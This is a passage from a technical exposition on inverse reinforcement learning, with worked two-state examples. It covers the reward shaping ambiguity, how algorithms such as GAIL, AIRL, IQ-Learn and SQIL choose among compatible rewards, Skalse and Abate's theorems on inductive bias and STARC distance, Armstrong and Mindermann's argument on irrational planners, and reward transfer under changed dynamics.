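because the terms cancel along each path. The right-hand side depends only on where the recordings start. It is the same for the demonstrator and the predicted agent, so subtracting one sum from the other leaves zero. With Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = 0, the gradient in the table gives

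0.1 × 3.81 + 1 × (−1.11) − 0.9 × (−0.81) = 0.

Each step of gradient ascent changes the reward only in directions perpendicular to the shaping directions, so the part of the reward along the shaping directions never changes. If the algorithm starts from zero, that part stays zero, and the limit is the one compatible reward perpendicular to every shaping direction. Any other compatible reward is this one plus a shaping term, so by Pythagoras's theorem it has a larger norm. Gradient ascent from zero therefore reaches the compatible reward with the smallest norm, even though its objective contains no penalty on large rewards.

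From any other starting point, it reaches the compatible reward closest to that point.

| Starting reward (A→A, A→B, B→A, B→B) | A→A | A→B | B→A | B→B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.73 | −0.04 | 0.04 | −0.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.73 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.27 |
| 0, 9, −10, −1 | 0.73 | 8.96 | −9.96 | −1.73 |

The third starting reward is pure shaping, with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10. Under all three starting rewards, the predicted policy chooses each action with probability 1/2. Since the gradient depends only on the predicted policy, the three runs take identical steps and have the same likelihood throughout. However, one run ends with a reward of 8.96 for going from A to B and another with −0.04.

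The result also depends on how the program represents the reward. Suppose it computes the A→A reward by multiplying a stored parameter by 10. Gradient ascent from zero now minimises the norm of the parameters instead of the rewards, and it ends at rewards of 0.97, 0.23, 0.25 and −0.49. Optimisers that adjust the step size separately for each parameter can also move the reward along shaping directions. In a neural network, one parameter affects the rewards of many state-action pairs, so the smallest-norm result does not hold in general.

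### Proved agreements with maximum entropy and economic estimators

Some algorithms that look different have the same solutions. Maximum entropy IRL, for example, starts from a question about policies: among those whose expected feature counts match the demonstrator's, which is the most random? To solve it, the algorithm attaches a weight to each matching condition. For fixed weights w, the best policy is the MCE policy for the reward w·φ. The best weights are those that minimise

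E[V(s₀)] − w·(demonstrated feature counts),

which is −L. Zeng and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, maximum likelihood and maximum entropy are dual problems and that their best values coincide. In the example, the greatest total entropy that matches the demonstrator is 5.00, and the highest discounted log-likelihood is −5.00.

The two methods therefore have the same set of optimal weights, so they return the same reward if the features determine the weights uniquely. With the two features for going to A and being in A, both methods have the same line of solutions, and where each one ends on that line depends on the starting point or solver. The duality theorem does not cover neural-network rewards, for which Zeng and colleagues prove only that their algorithm approaches a point where the gradient is zero.

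Economists derived the same estimator from a different model of choice. In Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm, each action has an extra payoff that the observer can't see and that varies randomly between choices. The agent always takes the action with the highest total payoff. If the extra payoffs follow a type I extreme value distribution, the agent's choices look like a softmax to the observer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) shows that Rust's algorithm and MCE IRL have the same policy and the same gradient when the reward is linear, which makes them equivalent. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* adds recursive logit, a model in which travellers choose a route one road at a time, to the models that share these equations under suitable assumptions.

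Rust's algorithm is slow because it must solve the decision problem again for every candidate reward. Hotz and Miller's conditional choice probability method avoids this by first estimating the demonstrator's policy. It then calculates each action's value under a candidate reward, assuming the demonstrator follows the estimated policy afterwards.

If the policy is known exactly, this shortcut doesn't change which rewards fit. Under a compatible reward, the demonstrator's policy is already the optimal MCE policy, so its values equal the optimal values. Conversely, if a softmax of the values calculated for a reward reproduces the demonstrator's policy, that policy is MCE-optimal for that reward. If no reward in the class fits exactly, the demonstrator's policy and the optimal policy have different values, so the shortcut can change the estimated reward.

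The nested pseudo-likelihood algorithm repeats the shortcut, each time replacing the policy estimate with the policy implied by the latest reward. Sanghvi and colleagues cite a proof by Aguirregabiria and Mira that the algorithm converges to Rust's solution if the first policy estimate is close enough to the optimal policy.

Sanghvi and colleagues also compared the methods on a grid with obstacles, a car that has to climb a hill, and a grid of coloured objects where a neural network represented the reward. With plenty of data, all the methods performed similarly on every measure, and the plotted rewards looked alike. One measure, EPIC, is a distance between rewards that ignores shaping, so two rewards can score low and still have different values. But computing times differed widely. On a 64-by-64 grid of coloured objects, MCE IRL took 10,699 seconds, nested pseudo-likelihood 341 and the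 conditional choice probability method 104.

### GAIL ends with a flat discriminator

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) shows that MCE IRL without a penalty on the reward is the dual of finding the policy whose discounted visit count for every state-action pair equals the demonstrator's. The rewards are the Lagrange multipliers on these equality constraints.

This explains the shaping ambiguity in another way. The example has four matching conditions, one for each state-action pair. But under any policy, the visits to each of the two states must equal the starts there plus 0.9 times the visits that lead there. Because of these two constraints, once two suitable visit counts match, the other two must match as well. Two of the four conditions are redundant, which leaves two of the four multipliers free.

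Adding a penalty on the reward makes the algorithm match the expert's visits approximately instead of exactly, and the form of the penalty determines how the remaining mismatch is measured. Ho and Ermon show that allowing only linear rewards with weights of length at most 1 gives Abbeel and Ng's feature matching. Their own method, GAIL, uses a penalty that produces the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only if the learner's visits match the expert's exactly.

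GAIL does this by training two models against each other. A discriminator estimates the probability that a given state-action pair came from the learner and not the demonstrator. The learner then changes its policy to lower the discriminator's estimates. For a fixed learner, the best discriminator is

D(s, a) = learner's visits / (learner's visits + demonstrator's visits).

With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the learner visits each state-action pair as often as the demonstrator does, so the discriminator's output D is ½ for every pair that occurs. The learner's reward, −log D, is then 0.69 for all four pairs in the example. This constant reward is not in the compatible set, because an MCE agent trained on it would go to A 50% of the time instead of 80%. GAIL's result is the learner's policy, and the discriminator is of little use on its own. In Ho and Ermon's harder simulated robot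 tasks, that policy almost always achieved at least 70% of the expert's performance.

GAIL also has an optional bonus for random behaviour, weighted by λ. The flat limit applies when λ is zero. Ho and Ermon used zero in all their tasks except one, where they also tried positive values such as 0.001. With a positive λ, the learner acts more randomly and no longer matches the demonstrator exactly, so the discriminator can still tell them apart. The discriminator's output then provides an MCE reward for the learner's policy, which is only close to the demonstrator's.

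### AIRL with and without a state-only reward

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the discriminator so that a reward would remain after training. Their algorithm, AIRL, uses

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)),

where π is the learner's current policy, f is a function the algorithm learns, and D is now the probability that the pair came from the demonstrator. When the learner matches the demonstrator, the best discriminator again gives ½ everywhere. This requires exp f = π, so

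f(s, a) = log π(a|s).

Without further restrictions, AIRL therefore converges to the log-policy reward, which is −0.22 for going to A and −1.61 for going to B in the example. *Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that this reward is a trivial solution to the likelihood problem. Anyone could obtain it by training a model to predict the demonstrator's actions and taking the logarithm of its probabilities.

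Fu and colleagues wanted a reward that did not depend on the demonstrator's policy in this way. They split f into a reward g and a shaping term built from a second function h:

f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

In the example, f must equal −0.22 when the agent goes to A and −1.61 when it goes to B. Subtracting the two equations for state A gives 0.9(h(A) − h(B)) = 1.39, so h(A) − h(B) = 1.54. The two equations for going to A have the same left-hand side and the same future term, so g(A) − h(A) = g(B) − h(B). Therefore g(A) − g(B) = 1.54, and g equals the state-only reward up to a constant.

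Splitting f into g and h does not determine g if g may also depend on the action, because for any h there is a g that makes f equal to log π. The result then depends on how training divides f between the two networks. Making g depend only on the state removes this ambiguity, but a state-only g may not fit the demonstrator. For example, no state-only reward fits the earlier demonstrator who chose A with probability 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B.

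Fu and colleagues prove that AIRL recovers a true state-only reward up to a constant when transitions are deterministic and the environment links its states closely enough. Kang describes the linking condition as a graph that must connect every state, where two states are neighbours if the agent can reach both from the same state in one step. The condition fails if the agent always alternates between a group of day states and a group of night states. The agent then spends every second step in the day states whatever it does, so an observer cannot tell from its behaviour whether it gets a bonus for being there.

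*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives cases that satisfy the original linking condition but in which AIRL still cannot recover the reward. The paper replaces that condition with one on the rank of the environment's transition matrix.

Random transitions cause a further difficulty. If turning left sometimes takes a taxi to the station and sometimes to the ring road, f differs between the two outcomes whenever h does. But the driver has only one probability of turning left, so f can't equal the logarithm of that probability in both cases. Kang shows that even if f is correct on average over the outcomes, recovering the reward requires the available actions to lead to sufficiently varied distributions of next states.

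### IQ-Learn and SQIL

IQ-Learn learns a Q-function and works out the reward from it:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s')], with V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a).

*IQ-Learn* (2021) proves that, for a fixed policy, Q-functions and rewards correspond one-to-one. Searching over Q-functions therefore leaves the shaping ambiguity unchanged.

Kang writes the objective as the demonstrator's average reward, minus (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)], minus a penalty on the reward. Together, the first two terms equal the likelihood L multiplied by 1 − γ, so shaping does not change their total. Only the penalty distinguishes between compatible rewards. Kang therefore describes the result as a preference built into the penalty, which is not evidence about the true reward.

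In its simplest version, the penalty is a weight c times the average of r²/4 over the demonstrator's discounted visits. As c approaches zero, the algorithm's reward approaches the compatible reward with the smallest average square. In the example, recordings that start in A give rewards of 0.28, −0.46, −0.44 and −1.18. These differ from the smallest-norm reward because the average counts errors in common state-action pairs more heavily.

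If c stays positive, the penalty also affects the policy. At the optimum,

predicted visits = demonstrated visits × (1 − cr(s, a)/2),

so the model predicts too few visits to pairs with positive rewards and too many to pairs with negative ones. A perfect match would need a reward of zero wherever the demonstrator goes, which would predict a coin toss. With a fixed penalty, IQ-Learn therefore does not reproduce this demonstrator exactly even with unlimited data.

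Another criticism, from Zeng and colleagues, is that IQ-Learn's rewards can be inaccurate because its learned Q-function does not strictly satisfy the soft Bellman equation, which links each action's value to the reward and the next state's value. The definition of r above guarantees that the equation holds when the calculation is exact, so the criticism applies to practical versions, which approximate Q and use only a sample of the next states.

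SQIL, which Zeng and colleagues describe alongside IQ-Learn, does not infer a reward. It gives the learner a reward of 1 for matching the demonstrations and 0 for anything else, then trains a Q-function on those rewards. If a demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, SQIL rewards only that action in that state. The demonstrator in the example takes both actions in both states, so unlimited demonstrations contain all four state-action pairs. All four pairs therefore get a reward of 1, regardless of how strongly the demonstrator prefers A.

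### Explicit rules for choosing a reward

A researcher can also decide in advance which compatible reward to report. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, define a canonical least-squares reward. They start from the log-policy reward and choose the function f of the state that minimises

Σ ρ(s, a) × (λ log π(a|s) + f(s) − γE[f(s')])².

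Here ρ(s, a) is the long-run share of time the demonstrator spends taking action a in state s. As f varies, the expression in brackets gives every compatible reward, and the rule picks the one with the smallest average square. This reward is unique because only f = 0 gives a shaping term of zero. The chosen reward always averages zero over the demonstrator's long-run behaviour, since otherwise subtracting a constant would make its average square smaller.

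*Just Classification and a Few Regressions* studies another kind of rule, which fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state. One version requires the rewards of the available actions to add up to zero. This version also has a unique solution, which an algorithm can calculate by estimating the policy and solving one linear equation for the Q-function.

| Rule | A→A | A→B | B→A | B→B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
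| Smallest norm | 0.73 | −0.04 | 0.04 | −0.73 |
| Canonical least squares | 0.29 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −1.16 |
| Rewards add up to zero in each state | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0.69 | −0.69 |

In this example, the least-squares reward is the smallest-norm reward with 0.44 subtracted from every entry. For the earlier demonstrator with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the two rewards differ by more than a constant, because the least-squares rule gives more weight to what the demonstrator does often.

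With an explicit rule for choosing a reward, two laboratories that use different software can agree on what they are estimating, but the chosen reward may not be the demonstrator's actual one. Belomestny and colleagues describe their reward as a representative of the compatible set and say that the ambiguity remains. If the demonstrator's actual reward were 0.77 in A and −0.77 in B, their method would still converge to the least-squares row of the table.

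## Does the choice among fitting rewards matter in the limit?

For the demonstrator who goes to A 80% of the time, different algorithms return different rewards that all fit the behaviour exactly. Whether the choice matters depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse and Abate prove that, if the behavioural model is right, then for any given use, either the choice makes no difference or no choice makes that use safe for every possible true reward.

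### Inductive bias as a function

Let f be the behavioural model and x the policy that an observer sees in the limit. Skalse and Abate define an inductive bias as a function I that assigns to every possible x a reward that fits it:

f(I(x)) = x.

If x is the policy of going to A 80% of the time, gradient ascent from zero gives I(x) = (0.73, −0.04, 0.04, −0.73), and AIRL without a state-only restriction gives I(x) = (−0.22, −1.61, −0.22, −1.61). The definition doesn't depend on how an algorithm arrives at its reward, so it treats priors, penalties and starting points alike. Some algorithms, such as feature matching with a random first policy, return different rewards on different runs. Skalse and Abate note that a similar result holds for these algorithms.

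Some algorithms, such as GAIL and IQ-Learn with a fixed penalty, have no inductive bias in this sense because the reward they return does not fit. The results below do not cover them.

### Why one bias is as safe as another

Let g be the intended use of the reward, such as computing an optimal policy or ranking all policies. Call a bias *safe* for this use if the returned reward always gives the same result as the true one:

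g(I(f(R\*))) = g(R\*) for every true reward R\*.

Skalse and Abate prove that a bias is safe exactly when any two rewards that produce the same behaviour also give the same result under g. This condition does not depend on I, so for any given use, either every bias is safe or none is.

The proof has two parts. First, suppose that rewards that produce the same behaviour always give the same result. Every fitting reward the algorithm could return produces the same behaviour as R\*, so it also gives the same result.

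Suppose that some bias is safe, and let R₁ and R₂ be two rewards that produce the same behaviour x. The algorithm's only input is x, so it returns I(x) in both cases. The bias is safe whether the true reward is R₁ or R₂, so g(I(x)) = g(R₁) and g(I(x)) = g(R₂). Therefore g(R₁) = g(R₂).

For example, an optimal agent always goes to B under both the original reward and the exit penalty, but the two rewards rank two other policies, alternating and always going to A, in opposite orders. An algorithm that returns one of these rewards gets this order wrong when the other is the true reward, so no rule for choosing between them is right in both cases. Either reward is enough if the only aim is to find the best policy.

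For a Boltzmann-rational or MCE demonstrator, all fitting rewards rank all policies the same way in the same environment, so an algorithm's bias toward one of these rewards doesn't affect the ranking. For example, the different rewards in the last section's tables that fit the 80% demonstrator all give the same ranking.

### When the demonstrator does not follow the assumed model

Skalse and Abate prove a corresponding theorem for misspecification, where the algorithm assumes the demonstrator follows model f but the demonstrator follows another model, h. As before, f must be able to explain every policy h might produce. The algorithm succeeds if its reward is equivalent to the true one for every true reward, both when the demonstrator follows h and when the demonstrator follows f. The theorem shows that either every bias for choosing among the fitting rewards succeeds or none does.

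If R₁ under f and R₂ under h lead to the same policy, the algorithm returns the same reward for both. That reward can be equivalent to both R₁ and R₂ only if R₁ and R₂ are equivalent to each other.

Requiring success under f as well matters a great deal, but a user who never meets such a demonstrator may not need it. In the earlier example, the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator has the original reward and a discount factor of 0.9, while the algorithm assumes 0.89. One of the rewards that fit under 0.89 makes always going to A the best policy under 0.9, although the demonstrator prefers B. But if the algorithm always picks the fitting reward that gives 0 to the best action in each state and a negative number to any worse action, it returns −1 for going to A and 0 for going to B. This reward ranks all policies as the original reward does.

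This choice works because every state is worth 0 to an optimal agent under the returned reward. The discount factor is then multiplied by zero, so assuming the wrong discount factor doesn't affect the fit. The same choice recovers the right ranking of policies for every Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, however wrong the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are, as long as the user ranks policies with the true ones. The log-policy reward does the same under the MCE model.

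The algorithm is still not robust by Skalse and Abate's definition. If a demonstrator used a discount factor of 0.89, the returned reward might rank policies at 0.9 differently from the demonstrator's true reward. But if all the demonstrators use 0.9, the algorithm's bias among fitting rewards can determine whether it ranks policies correctly or reverses a preference. This safe choice of reward contains little beyond the policy itself, since it records only how much worse each action is than the demonstrator's favourite.

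### A distance between rewards

These theorems treat every error alike, however small. To measure the size of an error, Skalse and Abate use STARC distance, short for "standardised reward comparison". Their standard version has three steps:

1. Replace each reward with the smallest-norm reward that shaping and successor redistribution can reach from it.
2. Divide the result by its norm, unless it is zero, so that scale no longer matters.
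3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

The table shows each reward after the first two steps and its distance from the original.

| Reward function | A→A | A→B | B→A | B→B | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.71 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Doubled, plus 5 | −0.71 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Entry bonus | −0.71 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Exit penalty | 0.22 | −0.46 | −0.48 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
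| Original times −1 | 0.71 | −0.04 | 0.04 | −0.71 | 1 |

A small distance between the learned and true rewards is necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss from trusting the learned one. Suppose a user switches to a policy that the learned reward rates at least as highly as the current one. Skalse and Abate prove that the loss under the true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. They also prove that some such switch loses at least another constant times the distance.

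That worst case includes switches between bad policies. The exit penalty is a distance of 0.57 from the original reward, but both rewards have the same best policy, so someone who only wanted that policy would lose nothing by using the exit penalty instead.

### How much a good choice can save

Let the diameter δ of a compatible set be the largest distance between any two of its rewards. If R₁ and R₂ are that far apart, the algorithm returns the same reward R for both, and by the triangle inequality

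d(R₁, R) + d(R, R₂) ≥ δ.

At least one of the two distances must be δ/2 or more. Even the best bias therefore gives an error of at least δ/2 for some true reward. A poor bias might give an error of δ, so choosing a reward near the middle of the set can at best halve the worst-case error.

When the optimal demonstrator always goes to B, every compatible reward is equivalent to one that penalizes staying in A, penalizes leaving B, and gives zero reward for going to B. Only the ratio of the two penalties affects how policies rank.

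| Penalty for staying in A | Penalty for leaving B | Largest possible distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.50 |
| almost 0 | 1 | 0.87 |

Equal penalties give a reward equivalent to the original. The set of fitting rewards has a diameter of 0.87, so no bias can guarantee an error below 0.44. The best available choice guarantees an error of at most about 0.50. It cannot reach 0.44 because the standardised rewards lie on a circle, and the midpoint of a straight line between two of them is not on that circle.

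So the choice matters here, although no choice brings the worst case near zero. Skalse and Abate still expect inductive bias to change few of their results, because the diameters they study are mostly either zero or large. Under a correct Boltzmann-rational or MCE model, the diameter is zero, so there is nothing to improve. When the diameter is large, the worst-case error is also large for any choice, because it is at least half the diameter. For optimal demonstrators, the diameter would be difficult to calculate, so they prove only that it can exceed zero, but they say they expect it to be large. The value of 0.87 in this small environment fits that expectation.

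A similar bound applies when the model is misspecified. Suppose the true reward is R₂, but under the assumed model the observed policy comes from R₁, which is at distance ε from R₂. The algorithm returns a reward within δ of R₁, so that reward is at least ε − δ from R₂.

For example, take the demonstrator who goes to A 80% of the time when in A and 50% of the time when in B. If this demonstrator follows the MCE model and the algorithm assumes Boltzmann rationality, ε is 0.20 and δ is zero. Every algorithm that assumes Boltzmann rationality and fits the policy exactly ends up 0.20 from the true reward, whatever its prior or starting point. With a wrong discount factor, δ is 1 and the bound rules out nothing, which is why a well-chosen bias could overcome the error in the earlier example.

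### When the observer knows something about the reward

The safety theorem requires a bias to succeed for every possible true reward, including bizarre ones. An observer may know enough to exclude many of them. Suppose the observer knows that the true reward in the two-state environment depends only on the state the agent enters, and an optimal demonstrator always goes to B. Entering B must then be worth more than entering A, and all rewards that fit this description give the same ranking of policies. This knowledge reduces the diameter from 0.87 to zero, and an algorithm that considers only such rewards will recover the ranking.

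If the assumption is false, we can't tell from the recordings, because a demonstrator who also dislikes leaving B behaves the same way. The algorithm then finds a reward that fits the recordings perfectly but may be as much as 0.68 from the true reward.

Skalse and Abate consider what happens when both the true reward and the returned reward must belong to a restricted set. Any use that was safe before the restriction remains safe, because a use that is safe for all fitting rewards is also safe for any subset of them. A use that was proven unsafe may become safe, because the restriction may exclude the rewards that made it unsafe. If the set has only one member, no ambiguity remains.

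Knowing that the true reward belongs to the set is not enough if the algorithm can still return rewards outside it. Skalse and Abate show that when the discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong, every compatible set has diameter 1, except when actions do not affect the next state and the discount factor is irrelevant. So whether the true reward is ordinary or strange, other compatible rewards could mislead the observer.

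One natural restriction is to rewards that don't depend on the next state. No two of these differ by successor redistribution alone, so the taxi example with its arbitrary rewards for the station and the ring road no longer arises. Yet two such rewards can still differ by shaping averaged over next states. If the assumed chance of reaching the station is 90% and the true chance is 89%, that average is wrong by

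0.01γ(Φ(station) − Φ(ring road)),

which can be any size. Restricting the reward to a single transition, an extreme form of sparsity, removes shaping as well. Even then, Skalse and Abate warn that the model may not tolerate wrong transition probabilities. If the assumed model is Boltzmann-rational, for instance, the error must have the same effect on behaviour as a change in β for every reward in the set.

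### Worst cases and averages

A bias can be unsafe and still nearly always give the right answer. Suppose that 99% of the optimal agents who always go to B have the original reward and 1% have the exit penalty. An algorithm that returns the original reward misranks policies for 1% of these agents, while one that returns the exit penalty misranks them for 99%. Neither is safe for ranking policies, since each fails for some true reward, but anyone who knew these proportions would prefer the first.

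Skalse and Abate sketch how to extend their analysis to probabilities. Suppose the true reward belongs to some set 95% of the time, such as the set of all rewards below some level of complexity, and the algorithm returns a member of that set whenever one fits. If all fitting rewards within the set are equivalent, the algorithm succeeds at least 95% of the time. The observer still has to know that true rewards are usually that simple, and cannot learn this from recordings of behaviour alone.

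Another option is to learn the proportions from people whose rewards are known. Schwarzer and colleagues prove, under mild technical conditions, that as the training data grow, their supervised method approaches the highest expected return possible given the observed behaviour, even if that behaviour is just a few recordings. The proof assumes that the training examples come from the same distribution as later cases and that the network can represent the average of the possible rewards. The guarantee only covers the average over people, so the method may still serve someone with an unusual reward badly.

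Skalse and Abate's results assume that the observer knows the policy exactly, but with finite data, algorithms with different biases can make different predictions even for a use that is safe in the limit.

### When the demonstrator's irrationality is also unknown

The ambiguity is much greater if the observer does not know how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this process a *planner*, a function p that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner includes all the demonstrator's skills and biases. The observer knows the whole policy π and looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

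Any reward can be part of such a pair, because the planner might return π regardless of the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with a theorem by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy the observer follows on the demonstrator's behalf, some reward makes the loss at least half of the largest loss possible. In the two-state environment with rewards between −1 and 1, the best possible value is 10 and the worst is −10, so the largest loss is 20 and no policy can guarantee a loss below 10.

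This result is again a worst case over all rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs of a planner and a reward that fit any policy and are almost as simple as possible. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. A bias towards simple explanations may therefore not work for real people, even though a planner that ignores its reward looks contrived.

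| Planner | Reward | What it would mean for a taxi driver |
|---|---|---|
| returns π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | The driver wants nothing and drives this way anyway |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for others | The driver wants only to make these exact turns |
| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for others | The driver hates these turns and always chooses the worst |

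The degenerate pairs are simple because each can be built from the shortest program that produces a fitting pair. One more instruction, which applies p to R, turns that program into one for π, and a few more lines turn π into any of the three degenerate pairs. In a reasonable programming language, each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest fitting pair. In a talk, Armstrong gives a typical example of the simplest explanations: "humans are fully rational", meaning that every decision anyone makes is the best one possible.

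The true pair also has an opposite that fits equally well, made up of −R and a planner that treats any reward as p would treat its negative. The two minus signs cancel, so the policy stays the same, and the complexity barely changes. Simplicity therefore gives little reason to conclude that people seek pleasure and avoid pain rather than that they want the reverse and are extremely bad at getting it.

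### Is the true explanation really more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as possible, but they only conjecture that the true pair is much more complex. One argument for the conjecture is that the true pair has to specify every human bias in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that people disagree about which behaviour is rational, and may change their minds when someone rewords or reorders the questions. A description of one person's behaviour would not settle those disagreements, so a "reasonable" pair must contain extra information. Armstrong and Mindermann add that centuries of work on rationality have produced no simple method for separating desires from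 mistakes.

The proof about degenerate pairs does not rule out that the true pair is the simplest explanation. The true pair may be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour, which is also complex. If a brain really works by applying a planner to a reward, the shortest program for π might contain both. A degenerate pair built from that program would then be slightly longer than the true pair, so a search for the simplest explanation would find the true pair first.

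Critics also object that the same argument would undermine physics. A physicist could explain all events by an empty initial state and a "law" that lists everything that happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in science. One difference is that someone who only wants to predict events can use any explanation that predicts them correctly, while someone who wants to help a person has to separate what the person wants from their mistakes. *preferences as an instinctive stance* makes a related distinction between attributing preferences to predict people and doing so to find out what they want. The objection still has some force, because physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, which they cannot learn from a list of events.

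The argument about opposite rewards does not depend on the conjecture, but it is weaker than it may appear. Under a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit of program length, a pair 10 bits longer than another starts out 1,024 times less probable. Unlimited data would preserve those odds, since both pairs predict the same behaviour. A simplicity prior could therefore favour the true sign quite strongly. But the programming language determines which pair is shorter, and a language designed around costs might favour the opposite sign.

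Other measures of simplicity don't clearly do better. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting running time as well as program length leaves at least the first degenerate pair among the simplest. Limiting only the reward's complexity would favour the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's would favour the two simple planners in the table. Requiring both parts to be similarly complex would exclude all three pairs, but one could build other degenerate pairs by using one degenerate explanation in some states and another in the rest.

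### Evidence from outside the choices

People's statements about what they want and their admissions of mistakes do not supply the missing evidence on their own, because speech is behaviour too. A planner can describe a person who lies or is confused about their own wishes, so an observer who takes the statements at face value is adding an assumption about how they relate to the reward.

Examining the demonstrator's internal algorithm may help more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand against Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want Bob to win because she is attracted to him, and have concluded from his confident play that he will. She calls either way, but her algorithm uses the cards in the first case and Bob's behaviour in the second. Someone who could read the algorithm could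 tell the two motives apart if they knew what its variables stood for, which is hard to find out for a human brain.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. Observation alone cannot justify these *normative assumptions*. They argue that people must already share some of them, since people often agree about one another's desires and errors. The supervised method of Schwarzer and colleagues learns the link between behaviour and reward from examples, so a programmer does not need to write such assumptions down. However, someone still has to decide which reward belongs to each training example, and that decision depends on normative assumptions.

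## When the learned reward is used in a changed environment

A learned reward is safest in the environment where the demonstrations took place. If the demonstrator really is Boltzmann-rational or follows the MCE model, and neither the transition probabilities nor the discount factor changes, all compatible rewards rank all policies alike. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* adds that, under the MCE model, compatible rewards also agree on how much better one policy is than another. For any two policies π₁ and π₂, the difference

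V^π₁(s) − V^π₂(s)

is the same under every compatible reward as under the true one. This is because shaping shifts both values equally.

The three rewards that fit the 80% demonstrator in the two-state environment illustrate this. All values in the table start from B.

| Reward | Always "go to A" | Always "go to B" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-policy | −2.2 | −16.1 | 13.9 |
| Smallest-norm | 6.6 | −7.3 | 13.9 |
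| State-only | 6.2 | −7.7 | 13.9 |

Any of the three rewards, even the log-policy reward, is therefore enough for comparing policies in this environment. According to the same paper, the exact reward matters for predicting what happens under other transition probabilities or another discount factor, and for interpreting the reward itself.

### Swapping the two actions

Suppose someone now swaps what the two actions do. The names "go to A" and "go to B" would be confusing after that, so call them button 1 and button 2. During the demonstrations, button 1 led to A and button 2 to B, and the demonstrator pressed button 1 80% of the time. After the swap, button 1 leads to B and button 2 to A. The learned rewards stay attached to the same states and buttons:

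| Reward | Button 1 in A | Button 2 in A | Button 1 in B | Button 2 in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-policy | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| Smallest-norm | 0.73 | −0.04 | 0.04 | −0.73 |
| State-only | 0.77 | 0.77 | −0.77 | −0.77 |

The log-policy reward is always higher for button 1, so an optimal agent keeps pressing it and ends up in B. The state-only reward is higher in A, so an agent optimizing that reward presses button 2 to get there.

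The smallest-norm reward takes a little more arithmetic. Staying in B gives 0.038 per step, which adds up to 0.38. If the agent leaves B, returns at the next step and then stays, it gets

−0.728 + 0.9 × 0.728 + 0.81 × 0.383 = 0.24.

Moving to A and staying there is worth −1.07, so the best plan from B is to stay. From A, the agent presses button 1, collects 0.73 and moves to B. After the swap, two of the three rewards therefore lead the agent to B and one leads it to A, although all three led it to A before.

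The rewards also give different forecasts of what the demonstrator would do after the swap, assuming the demonstrator still follows the MCE model:

| Reward | Where an optimal agent settles | Chance that the demonstrator goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-policy | B | 80% |
| Smallest-norm | B | 54% |
| State-only | A | 20% |

We can't tell from recordings made before the swap which forecast is right. The first is right if the demonstrator pressed button 1 because it was easier to reach, and the last is right if the demonstrator wanted to be in A.

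Shaping is no longer harmless because it added 0.9Φ(s') − Φ(s), where s' was the state the button *used to* lead to. The agent now arrives somewhere else, so the terms stop cancelling. Working through the leftover terms shows that every compatible reward now acts like the state-only reward plus a bonus c for pressing button 1 and a penalty of the same size for pressing button 2, with

c = 0.9(Φ(A) − Φ(B)).

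Φ is the shaping function that turns the state-only reward into the other reward. The bonus c is 0 for the state-only reward, 0.77 for the smallest-norm reward and 1.39 for the log-policy reward. The agent settles in A if c is below 0.69 and in B if c is above 0.69. Since Φ can be any function, c can be any number.

### Rewards that depend on the next state

The ambiguity is even greater if the reward may also depend on the next state. Before the swap, pressing button 1 in A never led to B, so the demonstrations did not constrain the reward for that transition. After the swap, pressing button 1 in A always leads to B. The other three state-button pairs change in the same way, so every behaviour is optimal under some compatible reward.

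Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the old and new transition probabilities, R₁ any reward, and L(s, a) any set of numbers at all. Successor redistribution under τ₁ can turn R₁ into a reward R₂ whose expected value under τ₂ is exactly L(s, a) for every state-action pair whose transition probabilities changed. The proof needs two equations for each such pair:

Σ τ₁(s'|s, a) R₂(s, a, s') = Σ τ₁(s'|s, a) R₁(s, a, s')

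Σ τ₂(s'|s, a) R₂(s, a, s') = L(s, a).

The first equation keeps the reward compatible with the demonstrations, and the second gives it the chosen value in the new environment. Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution.

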